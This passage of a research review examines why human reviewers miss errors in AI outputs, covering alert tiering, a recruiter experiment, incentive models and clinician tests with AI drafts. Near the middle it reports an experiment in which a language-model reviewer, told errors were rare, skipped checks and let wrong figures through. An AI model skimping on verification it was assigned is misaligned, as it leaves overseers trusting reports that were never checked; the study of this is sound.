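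Sorting alerts by severity, known as tiering, is a compromise. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the force of the alert cannot explain the whole difference. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, also found that tiering helped. However, when van der Sijs and her colleagues added seriousness levels to the text of alerts in Rotterdam, physicians were better informed but overrode more alerts, possibly because the labels showed them which ones they could safely skip.

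In a systematic review, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019), Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng concluded that hospitals may reduce alert fatigue by redesigning how clinicians interact with alerts and by tailoring alerts to the clinician's role. For *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), the Rotterdam team asked specialists, residents and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden alerts the hospital could turn off. They concluded that turning alerts off for the whole hospital was problematic, because physicians differed in their knowledge of drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients. Flags on summaries would raise the same difficulty, since a kidney specialist may not need a warning about a missing transplant assessment, but an emergency doctor would.

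Even heavily overridden alerts can be worth having. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review from AHRQ, found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with medication alerts reduces medication errors, and that improved or targeted versions reduce both errors and drug injuries. But a doctor can often judge a drug alert from what she already knows about the patient, while she may have to return to the chart to check a flag on a summary. If each check takes two minutes, a doctor using the checker in the example spends about four minutes per error found when the error rate is 10%, and about 22 minutes when it is 1%.

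## Recruiters given better or worse AI, and models of the cost of checking

A doctor who spends 22 minutes checking flags for every error she finds may decide to stop checking them. Economists and management researchers study that choice as a trade-off between effort and reward. One of them also ran an experiment that gave some people a more accurate AI than others for the same task, a comparison missing from most research on complacency.

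### The recruiter experiment

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided, one at a time, whom to invite to an interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an OECD survey of adult skills, so Dell’Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong. He paid recruiters their usual rate, which averaged $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

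He assigned recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three tools. The "good" AI was the best algorithm from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict the same test scores. It was right about 85% of applications. The "bad" AI combined two average algorithms from that study and was right about 75%. The third tool gave the right answer. He told recruiters in the instructions roughly how accurate their tool was.

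Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their tool, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 32 without feedback. The table covers those 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figures are the average for recruiters without AI plus the effect that Dell'Acqua estimated for each tool. The score out of 10 also reflects the recruiter's confidence, so a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

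| Tool | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| "Bad" AI, 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| "Good" AI, 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other recruiters and followed the tool much less often. They did not click on significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same information. This extra time fell from 12.5 seconds per application in the first 16 to 7.8 seconds in the last 16.

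Dell'Acqua concluded that people can make worse decisions with a better AI because they stop making an effort. His evidence is the score out of 10, which was higher for users of the 75% tool than for users of the better one (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after he adjusted for experience and initial accuracy). Users of the two tools made almost the same share of correct decisions (p = 0.52). Most of the benefit of the 75% tool went to recruiters who called themselves experienced, who gained 3.1 percentage points over similar recruiters without AI. Less experienced recruiters gained 0.4, but both estimates are too imprecise for a firm comparison.

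Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 18.8 seconds on an application and recruiters with no tool spent 20.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The 75% tool was the unusual one, because it made people work harder than they did alone. These times fit poorly with the way people usually retell Dell'Acqua's study, as evidence that good AI makes workers careless.

### What survives Collins's objection

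The blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that recruiters made about the same share of correct decisions with the good tool, the bad tool and no tool. It adds that the 85% tool on its own would have beaten every group except the one with the perfect AI. Recruiters given the 85% tool reached only 74%, so their changes made the result worse. For simple predictions like these, Collins would let the algorithm decide without recruiters.

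Collins also objected to what the recruiters were told about their tools. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well", with "a few mistakes", and the 75% tool as performing "well", with "some mistakes". He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the wording may have caused the differences between the groups. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more modestly. He doubts that a new experiment would find the same difference in scores, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

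The published figures also allow a rough count of the AI's mistakes that got through. A wrong decision is either an AI error that the recruiter accepted or correct advice that she overturned. If F is the share of decisions that followed the AI, E the AI's error rate and A the share of correct decisions, then

accepted AI errors = (F + E − A) / 2

By this calculation, recruiters accept about 7 of the 15 errors the 85% tool makes per 100 applications, and about 1 of the 25 the 75% tool makes. Taken at face value, the better tool let through several times as many errors, because the miss rate rose from 5% to 48% while the error rate fell by less than half.

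The reported 53% agreement with the 75% tool is hard to believe, however. Recruiters who were right 72% of the time without AI would have had to catch 24 of the 25 errors the tool made per 100 decisions. A recruiter who ignored the tool entirely would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, if her mistakes were unrelated to the tool's. Either the tool's accuracy on these 32 applications was not 75%, or "following the AI" means something other than agreeing with it. The figures for the 85% tool are more plausible, and they support Collins. Its users made 26 wrong decisions per 100, and about 18 of those came from overturning correct advice.

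The experiment still shows that people who are told a tool is less accurate spend more time on the task and follow the tool less. A hospital that announces its new summarizer as a great improvement may therefore lead clinicians to spend less time checking its summaries. The experiment does not show that the extra time led to more correct decisions, or that a better tool led to fewer correct ones.

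Collins's proposal to remove the human also does not carry over easily to chart summaries. The candidates' test scores were not in their applications, so a recruiter who disagreed with the algorithm had only her own judgment to rely on, whereas a clinician who doubts a summary can check it against the note.

### When effort is worth its cost

Dell'Acqua built a model to explain why a better tool might lead to worse decisions. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already analyzed the same tension in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, between an AI's better-aligned choices and an employer's need to keep a person motivated to learn about the case.

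In his model, each candidate is either good or poor, and the AI gives a signal s between 0 and 1. The density of s is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for poor ones, where a measures the AI's precision. If a is 1, the signal is pure noise. As a grows, signals for good candidates move toward 1 and signals for poor ones toward 0. The recruiter can act on the signal or make an effort that reveals whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort costs C, which is less than ½. She makes the effort only when the signal leaves the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C, because outside that range her risk of being wrong is smaller than C.

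Suppose half of the candidates are good and C is 0.2, so the recruiter examines an application whenever relying on the AI would give her more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

| AI's accuracy alone | Applications she examines | Wrong decisions by recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 94% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% |

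A reviewer with a useless AI examines everything and makes no mistakes, and a perfect AI makes none either. Between these extremes, she relies on an AI that is sometimes wrong, so their joint accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

The effort parameter C determines where the low point lies. If C is only 0.05, replacing a 75% tool with an 85% tool raises wrong decisions from 0.25% to 0.6%. If C is 0.2, the replacement makes almost no difference, and if C is 0.4, wrong decisions fall from 16% to 11%. A better tool does harm when checking takes little effort, because people were checking nearly everything with the worse one. When checking takes a lot of effort, people were already relying on the tool, so they gain when it improves. Rereading a chart takes a lot of effort, so by this model discharge summaries are less of a worry than outputs that take seconds to verify.

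Dell'Acqua assumed that effort always reveals the truth, a simplification he acknowledged. The assumption fits his own experiment badly, since recruiters working alone were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. It is more realistic for a clinician checking a summary, at least for fabrications, because the source note usually shows whether a statement is true.

### Paying people for accuracy

An employer who wants careful review could pay reviewers for correct results. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, described a problem with this, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns almost as much as a careful one. To make careful review worthwhile, the employer has to raise the reward as errors become rarer.

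According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, even where a person and an AI together would give the best results, a rational manager might hold back from adopting the better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The school's staff prepared this summary with generative AI and then edited it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. In their setup the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and catches an error with probability q(e). The output is then correct with probability

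1 − p(1 − q(e))

The term p(1 − q(e)) is the rate of escaped errors, which is the error rate times the miss rate. A little more effort improves the output only when the AI has made a mistake, so its benefit is proportional to p. Yin and colleagues proved that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p.

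Yin and colleagues illustrate this with simple curves, in which effort e catches a share e of the errors and its cost rises with the square of e. Suppose that full effort on one summary costs the reviewer $5 worth of time, so that catching 70% of errors costs her $2.45. If the hospital pays her R dollars per correct summary, she chooses e = R × p / 10. The table shows what the hospital must pay to keep her catching 70% of errors, and what happens if it leaves the payment at $70.

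| AI error rate | Payment needed to keep detection at 70% | Detection rate if payment stays at $70 | Escaped errors per 1,000 if payment stays at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $70 | 70% | 30 |
| 7% | $100 | 49% | 36 |
| 5% | $140 | 35% | 33 |
| 2% | $350 | 14% | 17 |
| 1% | $700 | 7% | 9 |

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who approved everything unread would earn $693 per summary on average, so nearly all of the money pays for the AI's accuracy. The hospital would spend about $100,000 for each error a reviewer caught, compared with about $1,000 at an error rate of 10%. It might sensibly stop paying for review long before the error rate fell to 1%.

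With a fixed payment, escaped errors first rise as the AI improves, then return to the original 30 when the error rate reaches about 4.3% and keep falling as it drops further. When the error rate halves from 10% to 5%, the miss rate more than doubles, from 30% to 65%, so slightly more errors escape. This increase depends on the shape of the curves, but it can occur without inattention or misplaced trust if the reviewer responds to her pay.

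Yin and colleagues also showed that the pay needed to motivate checking rises as errors become rarer under any rule in which pay depends only on whether outputs are correct and increases with correctness. Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers. For a risk-neutral reviewer, their general lower bound on pay grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate, while the flat payment grows with 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. Rules much cheaper than a flat payment may therefore exist, though the bound does not show how to design them. Paying reviewers for catching planted errors avoids the growth, because the employer decides how many errors to plant.

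These results come from mathematical models of a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and cares only about money and effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which offers evidence from people, attributes over-reliance on AI to poorly designed incentives. It reports that bonuses adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. The bonuses also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks, and could lead people to rely less on an AI that was plainly better than they were.

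### How long a sensible reviewer checks

Even a reviewer who wants to catch errors without being paid for each one has to decide when to stop looking. Lijo models this choice in minutes, which makes the argument from rational sampling quantitative. If an error is present, the chance that she finds it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, and an error she misses takes up c minutes later.

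She should keep checking until another minute no longer pays for itself, which happens when the chance that an undetected error remains has dropped to

κ / (c − R)

This expression does not include the AI's error rate, so a better AI lets her stop checking sooner but at the same level of remaining risk. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which gives a remaining risk of 0.85%, or 8.5 escaped errors per 1,000 drafts. At an error rate of 10%, she checks each draft for about 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of errors. At 5%, she checks for about 9 minutes and misses 17%, and at 1%, she checks for less than a minute and misses 85%. Her miss rate is inversely proportional to the error rate, so greater accuracy saves her time but does not reduce the number of escaped errors until the error rate falls below 0.85%, when she stops checking altogether.

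The exact balance depends on the assumptions. Lijo found that if the reviewer stops at the first error instead of finishing the draft, the rate of escaped errors rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% at an AI error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%. The rate also changes as the AI improves if the model uses a different detection curve.

The choice of c matters because the consequences of a missed error often fall on someone other than the reviewer. If the doctor counts only the one hour of trouble for herself instead of the ten hours that the error takes from everyone, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and she would not check any summarizer with an error rate below that.

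Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among projects. Each project takes a set time to prepare, then the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result for as long as she chooses. She wants as many projects as possible to succeed. Qi and Wang prove that if she judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always increases the number that succeed.

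Their equations also imply that the share of projects that fail rises as the AI improves, until she stops reviewing. Suppose that preparation takes nine times as long as the review needed to correct 63% of the AI's failures. If the AI fails half the time, she reviews enough to bring failures down to 8.5%. If it fails 20% of the time, 9.3% of projects still fail after her review, and if it fails 10% of the time, she no longer reviews and 10% fail. She completes more projects as the AI improves, but each is slightly more likely to be wrong, so if she were a doctor, her patients might not be better off.

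### Overestimating the AI

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. Qi and Wang show that if she overestimates the AI, a better one can, over a certain range, reduce the total number of successful projects. In the same example, suppose she believes that one AI fails 25% of the time when it really fails 50%, and that a better one fails 10% of the time when it really fails 32%. When she upgrades from the first to the second, she stops reviewing. The share of failed projects rises from 18% to 32%, and she completes 7% fewer successful ones. A reviewer who underestimates the AI still gains from each improvement, but more slowly.

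Lijo reaches a similar result. A reviewer who believes the AI's error rate is half its true value lets through twice as many errors, as long as the true rate is high enough for her to check at all. In his example, a reviewer who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the later damage, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes to needless checking.

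Qi and Wang argue that workers often can't correct such beliefs through experience, because the AI performs differently from one task to another and companies replace their models every few months. A clinician who has accurately judged one version of a summarizer may apply that judgment to the next version, which makes different mistakes.

Neither model has been properly tested on people. Qi and Wang report no experiment, and Lijo tested his predictions only on the AI reviewer that checked financial figures for him. He gave it 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, it found every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Every missed error was in a draft where the reviewer had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. Adding an instruction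 to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of the drafts still went out with a wrong figure.

This is close to the experiment Collins wanted, since the drafts stayed the same and only the description of their accuracy changed. But the reviewer was a language model whose instructions stated the price of a lookup and of a missed error, and it mostly calculated whether checking was worthwhile. It checked everything at error rates of 5% and above and nothing at 2% and below, switching near the break-even point for a full check. Lijo's prediction that escaped errors stay constant as the AI improves remains untested, because whenever the reviewer checked, it checked every line and no errors escaped.

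### Salaried doctors who sign

Hospitals do not pay salaried clinicians for each correct summary, so the formulas for accuracy pay do not apply to them directly. But clinicians are liable for what they sign, so they do face a penalty for errors. Yin and colleagues rule out penalties by assuming that pay cannot fall below zero. In the example with the $5 review, a penalty of $70 for each escaped error would keep the reviewer at 70% detection when the error rate is 10%, and a penalty of $700 would do so at 1%. The penalty has to grow as fast as the bonus did, but she pays it less often, so its average cost to her is $2.10 per summary in both cases. In principle, then, liability can sustain careful review as errors become rarer without costing more per summary.

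In practice, a penalty applies only if someone traces the harm back to the summary, which is especially hard for omissions. If one escaped error in 100 is traced, the penalties must be $7,000 and $70,000. If the penalty stays the same while the summarizer improves, detection falls just as it does in the table where the payment stays at $70.

Clinicians also care about their patients, which these models can represent only as a greater loss from a missed error. In Lijo's formula, a doctor who counts the full harm keeps checking at much lower error rates than one who considers only her own liability. Wharton argues that professional norms alone do not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but bases this on a theoretical model. The recruiters worked for an hour with a $20 bonus at stake, so they are weak evidence about people with a duty of care.

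Models that treat checking as a use of limited time fit clinical review best. A salaried doctor has a fixed working day, like the worker in Qi and Wang's model, and the minutes she saves on one summary go to other patients or tasks. Checking less may therefore lower the detection rate but improve care elsewhere, and nobody can judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile without knowing what she did with the time.

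The assumption that fits a physician least well is that she knows the AI's error rate. Wharton suggests making the AI's weaknesses predictable, so that people can focus their checking where it is likely to fail. The UC San Diego tool had a predictable weakness because it could read only a few notes at a time, and a physician who knew which notes it had read also knew which ones to open. With a better summarizer that reads the whole record but occasionally omits a fact, she can't tell where to look.

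## Clinicians tested on AI drafts that contain known errors

In the models of checking, a reviewer who makes the effort finds the error. Several research teams have given doctors AI drafts containing known errors and counted how many the doctors left in. The drafts were replies to patients, discharge notes and summaries, and nearly all the doctors worked in simulations.

### Four faulty replies among 18

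American patients often write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors:

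- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach virus

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to the medical news service epocrates. That count includes physicians who changed a draft but did not fix the problem adequately. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Fifteen of the 20 missed the child's ketoacidosis, although Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the signs in the message as textbook.

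Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 let each error through, so for each draft at least four physicians made edits but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful.

After the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 75% considered them safe and 70% considered them accurate. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply and 15 rated the drafts as safe, so at least 14 did both. This is the overestimation that Lijo, and Qi and Wang, warn about in their models, and the exercise would not have corrected it unless someone told the physicians which replies were wrong.

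Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. Their experiment could not test this, because every physician saw the same 18 drafts, 22% of which contained errors. It also cannot show how many errors physicians would catch if a tool got one reply in 100 wrong. Something other than the rarity of errors probably explains most of the physicians' misses, such as haste, trust in the drafts or the difficulty of noticing missing advice. Wolfe's volunteers missed no more than 16% of the tools when a tenth or half of the pictures contained one. The physicians missed two thirds of the errors, although the share of drafts with errors was between those two levels. The two tasks are very different, however.

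The study also had no group that answered the messages without AI. Some physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach virus on their own, in which case the draft did no additional harm.

How the 22% compares with the error rate in real use depends on what counts as an error. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency department visits in which 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Some controlled tests have found much lower rates, 3–4% for omissions and 1–2% for hallucinations. The experiment's designers considered its four errors significant, and hospitals would expect a good tool to make such errors in far fewer than one draft in five.

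### Hospital courses at NYU Langone

A doctor reviewing a discharge summary has to check an account of several days in hospital. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared AI drafts of this account with the ones clinicians had written for 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone in December 2023, each lasting four to eight days.

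Ten resident physicians did the editing. They read a patient's record for 10 minutes, without the discharge narrative, and then had 3 minutes to improve each version. They aimed to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of fabrications. Nobody told them which version the AI had written. Eight attending physicians, who also read each record for 10 minutes, then compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

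The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI versions and 44.8% in the clinicians' versions. They also changed the meaning of the AI versions less, by 2.4% compared with 4.9% on a software measure of similarity. Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were closer to the standard. The attending physicians' ratings partly support this, with the edited AI versions rated clearly more complete and about equally concise and cohesive.

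The attending physicians also saw more fabrications in the edited AI versions. They judged the clinician's version freer of fabrications in 52 of the 200 comparisons (26%) and the AI version freer in 19 (9.5%), and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they considered the clinician's version only slightly better, and in discussions they attributed many of the AI's fabrications to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues call these results the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now.

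The residents may have edited the AI drafts lightly because the drafts needed fewer changes or because the residents accepted fluent text more readily. Both could be true, since a draft can be more complete and still contain more invented detail. The study does not give a miss rate because the attending physicians rated only the edited versions, so the residents may have removed most of the fabrications from poor drafts or hardly any from good ones.

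Small and colleagues say that their time limits may have been too strict and may have inflated the number of errors that got through. In normal work, the clinician who signs a discharge summary has usually treated the patient, but the residents knew the patients only from 10 minutes of reading. The clinicians' versions also had an advantage because people who knew the patients wrote them. But few clinicians spend 10 minutes on an unfamiliar chart before using a summary of it, so the residents had more time than most clinicians would take in that situation.

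Blinding may also have failed. Small and colleagues acknowledge that editors and raters could have recognized the AI's style, and an attending physician who expects an AI to invent things may look harder for inventions in its text. The raters gave identical scores in only 26–47% of cases, and the statistical analysis treated the two ratings of each pair as independent.

The tool is now out of date. GPT-3.5 summarized each note and GPT-4 combined those summaries into daily ones, so the final draft was a summary of summaries. This caused many of the errors in the order of events, and newer models can read enough text at once to avoid summarizing in stages. NYU Langone and Epic have since added citations to the source notes. The study does not show whether residents would catch a larger or smaller share of fabrications if newer drafts contained fewer.

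### Emergency discharge notes in Seoul

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tracked a single fabrication in an AI draft to see which doctors removed it. Their study at a large hospital in Seoul, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, adapted a small language model to write discharge notes and ran it on the hospital's own computers. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then did the same cases in a different order by editing the AI's drafts.

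An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a miss rate of 17%, much lower than the two thirds in the portal-message study, but it is based on one error and six readers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%.

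The physicians had also written a note on the same patient earlier that day, so they had already considered what treatment the patient had received. Clinicians do not normally have this advantage. A doctor reading an unfamiliar patient's summary would have no memory of the treatment that could expose an invented splint. The error was also a concrete claim about a physical procedure, which is probably easier to notice than a wrong date or a missing reason.

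Song and colleagues did not report whether the physicians restored the six omitted facts when they edited the drafts. They checked the handwritten notes instead, and 21 of the 36 notes on those cases (58%) left out the same fact. They concluded that the omitted facts were minor, but the physicians may have overlooked them, as the AI did. The 58% figure is a rare measurement of what clinicians leave out when they work unaided, but it covers only the facts the AI omitted. The physicians may have left out a larger number of facts that the AI included, because independent raters scored the AI drafts higher for completeness than the handwritten notes.

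Editing cut the median time per note from 69.5 seconds to 32 but didn't make the notes more accurate. On a five-point scale for correctness, three independent emergency physicians gave the unedited drafts 4.45, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The raters had seen each draft six times by the end. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the drafts and the edited notes no longer differed in correctness, though the edited notes were still more concise. The five physicians whose notes were closer to the AI's wording than to their own earlier notes had mainly polished the drafts.

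Trials of diagnosis had a similar result. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that randomized trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues did not find that physicians with AI automatically outperformed the AI alone. In the Everett trial, physicians who used AI did better than those who used conventional resources, so the AI improved the physicians' performance more than they improved on the AI's.

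### Clinicians who search with the source open

The best measurement of how well clinicians find omissions comes from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of software that marks likely errors in AI summaries of medical records. Three clinicians reviewed summaries of hospital stays and of recorded consultations, with the source text open, and were asked to highlight important content that the summaries had left out. In 38 reviews without the software's marks, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review.

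These clinicians knew they were looking for omissions, had the source in front of them and spent nearly four times as long on review as NYU Langone's clinicians did before a visit. Omissions were also common, especially in the hospital summaries. Ordinary practice is unlikely to offer reviewers better conditions, yet these clinicians still missed half of the omissions.

Part of that half reflects disagreement about what counts as an omission. GPT-5 listed the omissions, using a clinician's own summary as a guide to what mattered. When two other clinicians labeled omissions in a sample of the documents, their agreement score with GPT-5 was 0.80 for hospital stays and 0.66 for consultations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.85 and 0.72. A reviewer who read every line could therefore still be counted as missing an item that she considered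 unimportant.

With the software's marks, the clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. Software, not clinicians, checked the edited summaries for omissions. By its labels, editing had reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the marks, so noticing more omissions may not have led to more complete summaries. The study was also small, with 75 reviews.

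Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, offer a reason why clinicians might overlook omissions. They audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. The notes averaged 10.7 differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and in one of the collections more than half of the differences were missing facts. The audit's standard was stricter than clinical documentation requires, since a good note can leave out things a patient mentioned. But a doctor who would leave a fact out of her own note is unlikely to notice that an AI has left it out.

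Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in the portal-message experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Foroughi's volunteers, by contrast, overlooked problems the machine had missed about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The portal-message result comes from only four drafts, and the patient's short message contained all the signs of ketoacidosis. When a chart summary omits a kidney-transplant assessment, the evidence may be in a note from three years ago, so omissions and factual errors are unlikely to be equally easy to find in chart summaries.

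The closest thing to a test that varied the number of errors used radiology reports. In *RadMatch* (2026), which proposes a way to score such reports, four radiologists marked errors in reports with different numbers of planted errors, without knowing how many each report contained. The last column assumes that the average number planted was the midpoint of each range.

| Planted errors per report | Errors marked per reading | Marked as a share of planted |
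|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 1.3 | 87% |
| 3–4 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 5–7 | 4.2 | 70% |

The share did not fall when a report contained fewer errors, and it may have risen. The percentages are rough, because the radiologists may have marked problems that nobody had planted. More importantly, the radiologists' only task was to find errors, and reports with many mistakes were mixed with reports that had few. Like Foroughi's volunteers, who watched good and bad displays side by side, they had no reason to trust the next report. The result therefore doesn't show how well a doctor would catch an error after reading 200 correct summaries in a row.

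The radiologists also judged 71% of the hallucinations they marked to be clinically insignificant, although the designers had meant every planted error to matter. Clinicians may leave some errors in AI drafts because they notice them and think them harmless, but that is a weak explanation for why physicians let through the missed blood clot.

### Trials of wrong advice

Other experimenters have given clinicians a wrong diagnosis instead of a faulty text. They compared clinicians' accuracy with and without the advice, which the portal-message experiment did not do.

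*AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at diagnosing written cases. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people, some of it labeled as AI advice. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. The many errors that colleagues have already written into hospital notes may therefore mislead readers as much as AI errors do.

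*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were without advice, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time on their own. If they were right half the time without advice, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise their accuracy to 91%.

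Less experienced clinicians seem to gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared. The least experienced physician in Seoul fits this pattern, but a single physician is weak evidence for it.

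These studies find that wrong advice has a considerable effect on whether clinicians reach the right answer, but they are less informative about chart summaries. A doctor given a suggested diagnosis can form her own view from the same case description, whereas a doctor who reads a summary in place of the record has no separate evidence until she opens the notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify, and few outputs take longer to verify than a summary of a thick chart. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a plausible concern that the fluent prose of language models increases the effect further, but reports that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

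In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI whose mistakes occurred naturally. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), the trial's strict definition counted the pathologist's diagnosis as harmed by adopting the AI's mistake. Overall, pathologists were less accurate with AI in 32 observations and more accurate in a larger number.

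The 10% figure excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway, so it is not a miss rate as this report uses the term. It still suggests that experts do not automatically follow an AI that is right 98% of the time, at least when they can look at the evidence themselves.

### No test at two error rates

No published experiment appears to have varied the error rate of AI summaries and counted the errors clinicians missed at each rate. The portal-message study used a fixed rate of 22%, Dratsch and colleagues used 30% for their mammograms, and the rate in the pathology trial was whatever its AI produced. The claim that clinicians catch a smaller share of errors as summarizers improve therefore rests on studies of other people doing other tasks.

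Comparing the studies does not show whether clinicians miss more errors when errors are rarer. Physicians missed about 67% of errors in a study where 22% of drafts were faulty and 17% in one where 2% of drafts contained fabrications, the opposite of what complacency predicts. But the studies also differed in the errors themselves, the time allowed and the doctors' knowledge of the patient, and any of these could outweigh the effect of rarity.

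According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people using automated diagnostic aids outside medicine depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants. If clinicians behave the same way, they will be somewhat more likely to follow any given error from a better summarizer, but this increase may be small compared with the drop in errors.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* uses a computer simulation based on data about how people rely on AI. When the simulated AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the clinicians' reliance on it rose by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For complex tasks and clinicians with no experience, the predicted share of wrong decisions fell from 41% to 26% at 70% accuracy and to 9% at 90%. It also fell in every other group.

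This result is a model's prediction, and it follows largely from the slope that the model's designer chose for reliance. The starting level matters even more. Simulated reliance was never below 0.42, so it could have risen at most 2.4 times. The AI's errors fell fivefold, so no slope could have made the most accurate AI the most dangerous one.

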